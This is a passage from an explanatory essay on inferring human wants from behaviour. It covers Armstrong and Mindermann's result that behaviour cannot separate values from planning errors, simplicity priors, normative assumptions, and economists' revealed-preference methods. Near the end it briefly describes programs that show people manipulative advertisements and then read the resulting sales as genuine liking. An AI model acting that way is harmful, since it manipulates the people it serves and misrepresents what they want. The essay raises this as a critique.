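The ambiguity would matter to anyone acting on the tenant's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about how far a course of action falls short of the best one under a given reward function. Whatever the helper does, he falls short by at least half the largest possible amount under some reward function. He can't rule that reward function out without an assumption about how the tenant plans.

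The theorem alone is not surprising, because any set of facts fits many theories. Scientists usually choose among them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's more important claim is that simplicity doesn't help separate wants from mistakes.

### Why the simplest reading is not the sensible one

They use Kolmogorov complexity, so the simplest reading is the one with the shortest program. Suppose the shortest program for the tenant's full policy is a million bits long. Each reading consists of a planner and a reward function, and applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. No reading can therefore be much shorter than a million bits, because it would then provide a shorter program for the policy.

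The three odd readings come very close to this minimum. For the perfect planner, a program needs only the policy and a line or two more to give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and pick the action with the highest reward. The sensible reading has to specify her actual biases and how strong each one is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine and specify how strong it is for each person.

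A standard way to favour simple explanations is to halve an explanation's starting probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. If the sensible explanation of the tenant's behaviour needs 100 more bits than an odd one, the starting odds against it are about 10^30 to 1. Watching her would never change those odds, because both explanations predict everything she does.

The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the program for the sensible reading is just "0" and the program for every other reading is pages long. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by assuming a "reasonable" language, meaning one that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number. Defining a reasonable language in general is an old unsolved problem.

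They also conjecture, but haven't proved, that the sensible reading is more complex. In support, they cite evidence that judgements of rationality differ between and within cultures, and that the order of questions can change what someone says about her own values. They add that in thousands of years of trying, nobody has found a simple way to infer wants from behaviour. This evidence is suggestive, but disagreement mainly shows that there are many sensible readings, and the conjecture would be false if even one of them were simple.

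The mirror-image problem doesn't depend on the conjecture, because reversing both the planner and the reward function adds little more than two minus signs to the program. So even if somebody found a sensible reading that was very simple, its simplicity would give no good reason to think the tenant wants to save money rather than waste it.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the odd readings either. Nor does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function, since each odd reading has at least one very simple part. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex would exclude the three readings in the table, but an observer could get around this by combining them, using a fitted reward in half of all situations and a fixed policy in the rest.

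### Assuming that people do their best

Narrowing down the possible explanations of someone's behaviour therefore requires an assumption about their wants or planning that we can't learn by observing them. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. They think people must already share such assumptions, since people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational.

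In a comment on Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (2017), the computer scientist Rohin Shah suggested assuming that people do as well as their limited resources allow. The observer would then have to infer only the reward function. Shah thought the idea was worth investigating but far from obviously accurate. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that many biases might count as the best use of limited computation in the environments where humans evolved, but that showing this seems extremely difficult. This approach would also treat evolution's goals as roughly the person's own, which they certainly aren't.

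Even if the assumption is true, the same behaviour can fit different wants. In Ortega and Braun's formula, a tenant who would gain $540 by switching, and for whom a unit of thinking costs $200, switches 13% of the time. A tenant who would gain $270, and for whom a unit costs $100, switches equally often, because only the ratio of gain to cost matters. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives an exact test of whether someone's choices fit rational inattention. If they do, the method yields a set of possible utilities and attention costs. The assumption may also become impossible to refute if the observer can choose the costs freely.

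Economists face much the same limit when they assume that people plan ahead well, apart from random variation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that someone's policy, or how they choose in each situation, isn't enough to infer their rewards, beliefs and patience all at once. Knowing one of them helps. For instance, if a player who is serving wants only to win the game, economists can use her choices to estimate what she believes about her chances.

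### Comparing many tasks

Shah was more interested in comparing many tasks and assuming that the same planner is behind all of them. Suppose the tenant also overpays for her telephone and her bank account until someone mentions an alternative. The observer can explain all three cases by assuming that she wants to save money and that her planner overlooks what nobody mentions, whereas if he assumes a perfect planner, he needs a separate odd taste for each. When he turns to her electricity bill, the planner that overlooks things again lets him explain her behaviour with a simple wish, so Shah would count it as the better one.

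Shah expected this test to eliminate every reading except the sensible one and its mirror image. The observer could then choose between those two by assuming that people are closer to rational than to perverse on simple tasks. If the tenant picks up a $20 note from her own doormat, she presumably wants it.

People ordinarily judge each other this way, and it seems a good method, but it relies on another normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what she would do in every task, so the extra tasks give him no new behaviour to observe. They help only if he assumes that she uses the same planner in all of them and that her goals within each task are simple. Shah accepted that the inference is less clear when an observer wants to learn all of someone's values from her whole life, which isn't divided into tasks.

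Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming*, tried to have a program learn people's planning biases from data. One of their methods trained on examples in which the reward was given. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) can handle behaviour with any kind of mistake, but it also needs training examples with known rewards. These are easy to provide in an artificial maze, but for real people somebody other than the program has to judge what they wanted in each example.

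### Looking inside the head

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behaviour, so evidence about how someone reached a decision might help. In an appendix, they imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She has a very strong hand and will lose only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet.

A card player who calls Bob's bet may want money and have judged from the cards that she would probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he would. If an observer could see that she estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called whenever it exceeded one half, he would conclude that she wants money. If he saw that she estimated it from Bob's behaviour and called only when it was below one half, he would conclude that she wants to flatter Bob.

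But this works only if he knows which part of the calculation represents the chance of winning, and Alice's brain has no labels like those a programmer can add to a program. Seeing how she plays other hands, such as ones where she knows Bob's cards, would also help, but interpreting her play there also requires assumptions about her.

*Anchoring vs taste a model* gives an example of such an assumption. A simple agent will pay either £1 or £3 for a bar of chocolate. In one case the price depends on a film, and in the other on whether the chocolate contains nuts. One part of the agent describes the situation, and another part uses the description to set a price. The description mentions the nuts but leaves out the film, which affects the price anyway. If an observer assumes that facts missing from the description don't matter to the agent's goals, he can call the effect of the nuts a taste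 and the effect of the film a bias. This assumption is plausible for the chocolate, but it would be unsafe for people if some of what they care about never enters their descriptions of a situation.

### Believing what people say

Regret is the most natural evidence that a person has made a mistake. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong proposes building on this, and observes that almost everyone agrees that a bias like the one involving social security numbers isn't a human value. A later post, *Normative assumptions answers emotions and narratives*, extends the idea from regret to other things people say. Shah made the related suggestion that a bias is something a person would be happy to have removed.

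Talk is also behaviour, so the table already includes it. If the tenant says she wishes she had switched years ago, a defender of the perfect planner can answer that she simply enjoys saying so. To reject that answer, the observer has to assume that people mostly mean what they say about what they want. This is a modest assumption for insurance, but a worse one for the subjects that interest Hanson, such as why people give to charity, where people have reasons to deceive others and themselves. Shah agreed that when words and actions conflict, the actions may be the better guide. Armstrong thought that defining values by what people say was useful but "probably has some hideous edge case failures".

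Another reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* proposed inferring preferences from how people learn instead of what they say. The reader imagined a toddler choosing between a cupcake and a cricket. At first the toddler eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth time reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. An observer can infer that the toddler prefers cupcakes by assuming that people move towards what they want when they face the same choice repeatedly. That assumption is much weaker than full rationality, but it doesn't help with a choice that someone makes only once.

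None of these assumptions is safe for every purpose, but the theorem doesn't make the perverse planner equally reasonable. It implies only that the reasons for preferring these assumptions must come from something other than behaviour. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* argues that even a simple assumption can single out a very complex reward function. The theorem also applies to anyone who infers indifference from inaction, so Hanson and Caplan need an assumption about planning as much as Salamon does.

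### What inconsistent choices reveal

Economists usually assume that people pick the best option they notice. This assumption rules out people who deliberately choose what they want least, but economists still have to work out which options people noticed. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) adds the assumption that removing an option a person hadn't noticed doesn't change which others she notices.

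Suppose a woman eats at a canteen that serves pasta, soup and rice but often runs out of something.

| Dishes left | What she chooses |
|---|---|
| Pasta, soup, rice | Pasta |
| Pasta, soup | Pasta |
| Soup, rice | Soup |
| Pasta, rice | Rice |

A diner picks pasta over soup, soup over rice and rice over pasta. No fixed ranking explains these choices if she always notices every dish, but two explanations work if she sometimes overlooks one. She may like rice best, then pasta, then soup, and overlook the rice whenever there is soup. Or she may like pasta best, then soup, then rice, and overlook the pasta when there is no soup.

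She prefers pasta to soup under both explanations, and the observer can work this out from her choices. When the soup disappears from the full menu, she switches from pasta to rice. Its disappearance would have made no difference if she hadn't noticed it, so she had noticed the soup and chose pasta anyway. The observer still can't tell where rice ranks.

The method can draw conclusions only from inconsistent choices. Someone whose choices never conflict may have considered every option, or may have noticed only what she chose. The tenant who renews every year is consistent, so the method can't show whether she would prefer the cheaper company. The added assumption can also fail, because removing an unnoticed product from a crowded shelf may make another easier to see.

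### Leaving out the mistakes

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel wanted to judge what is good for people without assuming how they choose. Under their 2009 proposal, as Masatlioglu and colleagues describe it, one option is better for a person than another if, when both are available, she sometimes chooses the first and never chooses the second. Before applying this test, observers may exclude choices they have good reason to consider mistaken.

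Masatlioglu and colleagues show how this can go wrong when nobody detects the mistake. In their example (which uses letters instead of cereals), a shopper looks only in a supermarket's first aisle, which holds two products. She likes oats best, then muesli, then granola, then cornflakes. The shop puts cornflakes and granola in the first aisle whenever it has them. Muesli never shares an aisle with cornflakes, because both come in big boxes, and oats go in the first aisle only if there is room left after everything else is placed.

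She never buys muesli when the shop has cornflakes, because the muesli is then in the second aisle. When the shop has only those two, she buys cornflakes. By Bernheim and Rangel's rule, cornflakes are better for her, though her other choices reveal that she prefers muesli. With all four products in stock, she buys granola. When the cornflakes sell out, she switches to muesli, and when the granola sells out too, she switches to oats. By the reasoning from the canteen, she prefers muesli to granola and granola to cornflakes.

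Bernheim and Rangel accept that observers should allow for a person's mistake if they know she was wrong about what was on offer. An observer who has seen a shop's shelves could therefore discard the choices a shopper made because she misunderstood what was there. But the evidence for discarding them comes from the shelves, not from her purchases. Economists who call choosing a dominated health plan a mistake similarly rely on what employees misunderstood about insurance, and on the assumption that employees would rather have more money.

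### Counting swaps

Apesteguia and Ballester (2013), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, look for the ranking of options that best fits all of a person's choices. For each choice, they count the available options that the ranking places above the chosen one, since each would have to swap places with it to make the choice consistent with the ranking. They select the ranking that requires the fewest swaps across all choices.

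Suppose a man makes 100 choices at a canteen. He picks pasta over soup 48 times, soup over rice 48 times, and rice over pasta twice. He also picks soup twice when offered all three.

| Ranking, best first | Swaps needed |
|---|---|
| Pasta, soup, rice | 4 |
| Soup, rice, pasta | 48 |
| Soup, pasta, rice | 50 |
| Rice, pasta, soup | 52 |
| Pasta, rice, soup | 54 |
| Rice, soup, pasta | 98 |

The swaps method ranks pasta first. Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks rice above pasta because he never chose pasta when rice was available. That ranking is based only on the four occasions when both were on the menu, while the swaps method uses all 100. If his choices on those four occasions were mistakes, the swaps method is right.

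Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their method finds a person's true ranking in standard models where she has one and makes random mistakes. But the method measures inconsistency, and a lasting mistake can be perfectly consistent. If the commuter takes the slower train every morning because of a misleading map, an observer who ranks the train first needs no swaps to account for her choices. The failures that most need explaining, such as typing with two fingers for decades, tend to be consistent in this way.

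### Whether there is one set of wants to find

All these methods are meant to find wants that exist before anyone measures them. Christiano suspects that cognitive science may instead show that the question "wasn't well defined". He doubts there is a good answer to what a perfect version of a person would do. He thinks that if the human brain is optimising for anything, it is most likely reproductive success, which isn't what people mean when they say what they want.

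Armstrong illustrates the doubt with a machine that presses one button until somebody outside presses a switch, and then presses another. Its goal may be to press the first button, and the switch overrides that goal. Its goal may be to press the second, and the switch frees it to do so. Or the switch may change its goal. The observer knows the machine's entire program, so no hidden fact could settle which is right. One reader answered that the machine, like a retractable pen, has no goals. Armstrong replied that many values people haven't examined closely are like this, because considerations that may have nothing to do with value sway them.

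Advertising can work like the switch. Armstrong and Mindermann describe programs that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from the sales that the buyers really like the products. The advertisements may have changed what the buyers want or led them to act against their wants, and their purchases look the same either way.

The experiment with social security numbers gives a stronger reason to doubt that behaviour alone can separate wants from mistakes. If a woman would pay $10 for a bottle of wine after thinking of a low number and $20 after thinking of a high one, she may have had no price in mind beforehand. Averaging the two prices would not show that she really values the wine at $15.

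However, wants can be vague without being absent. Another reader compared them to baldness, which people can recognise without a definition that settles every borderline case. A woman can know that she went to the shop for milk, even if a philosopher could construct a theory on which she detests it. The doubt is strongest for exact values and for tastes people have never had to think about, and much weaker for simple comparisons, such as whether someone would rather pay less for the same insurance. An observer may have good reason to think the tenant would like to keep her $600, even if there is no exact amount of paperwork she would accept in return.
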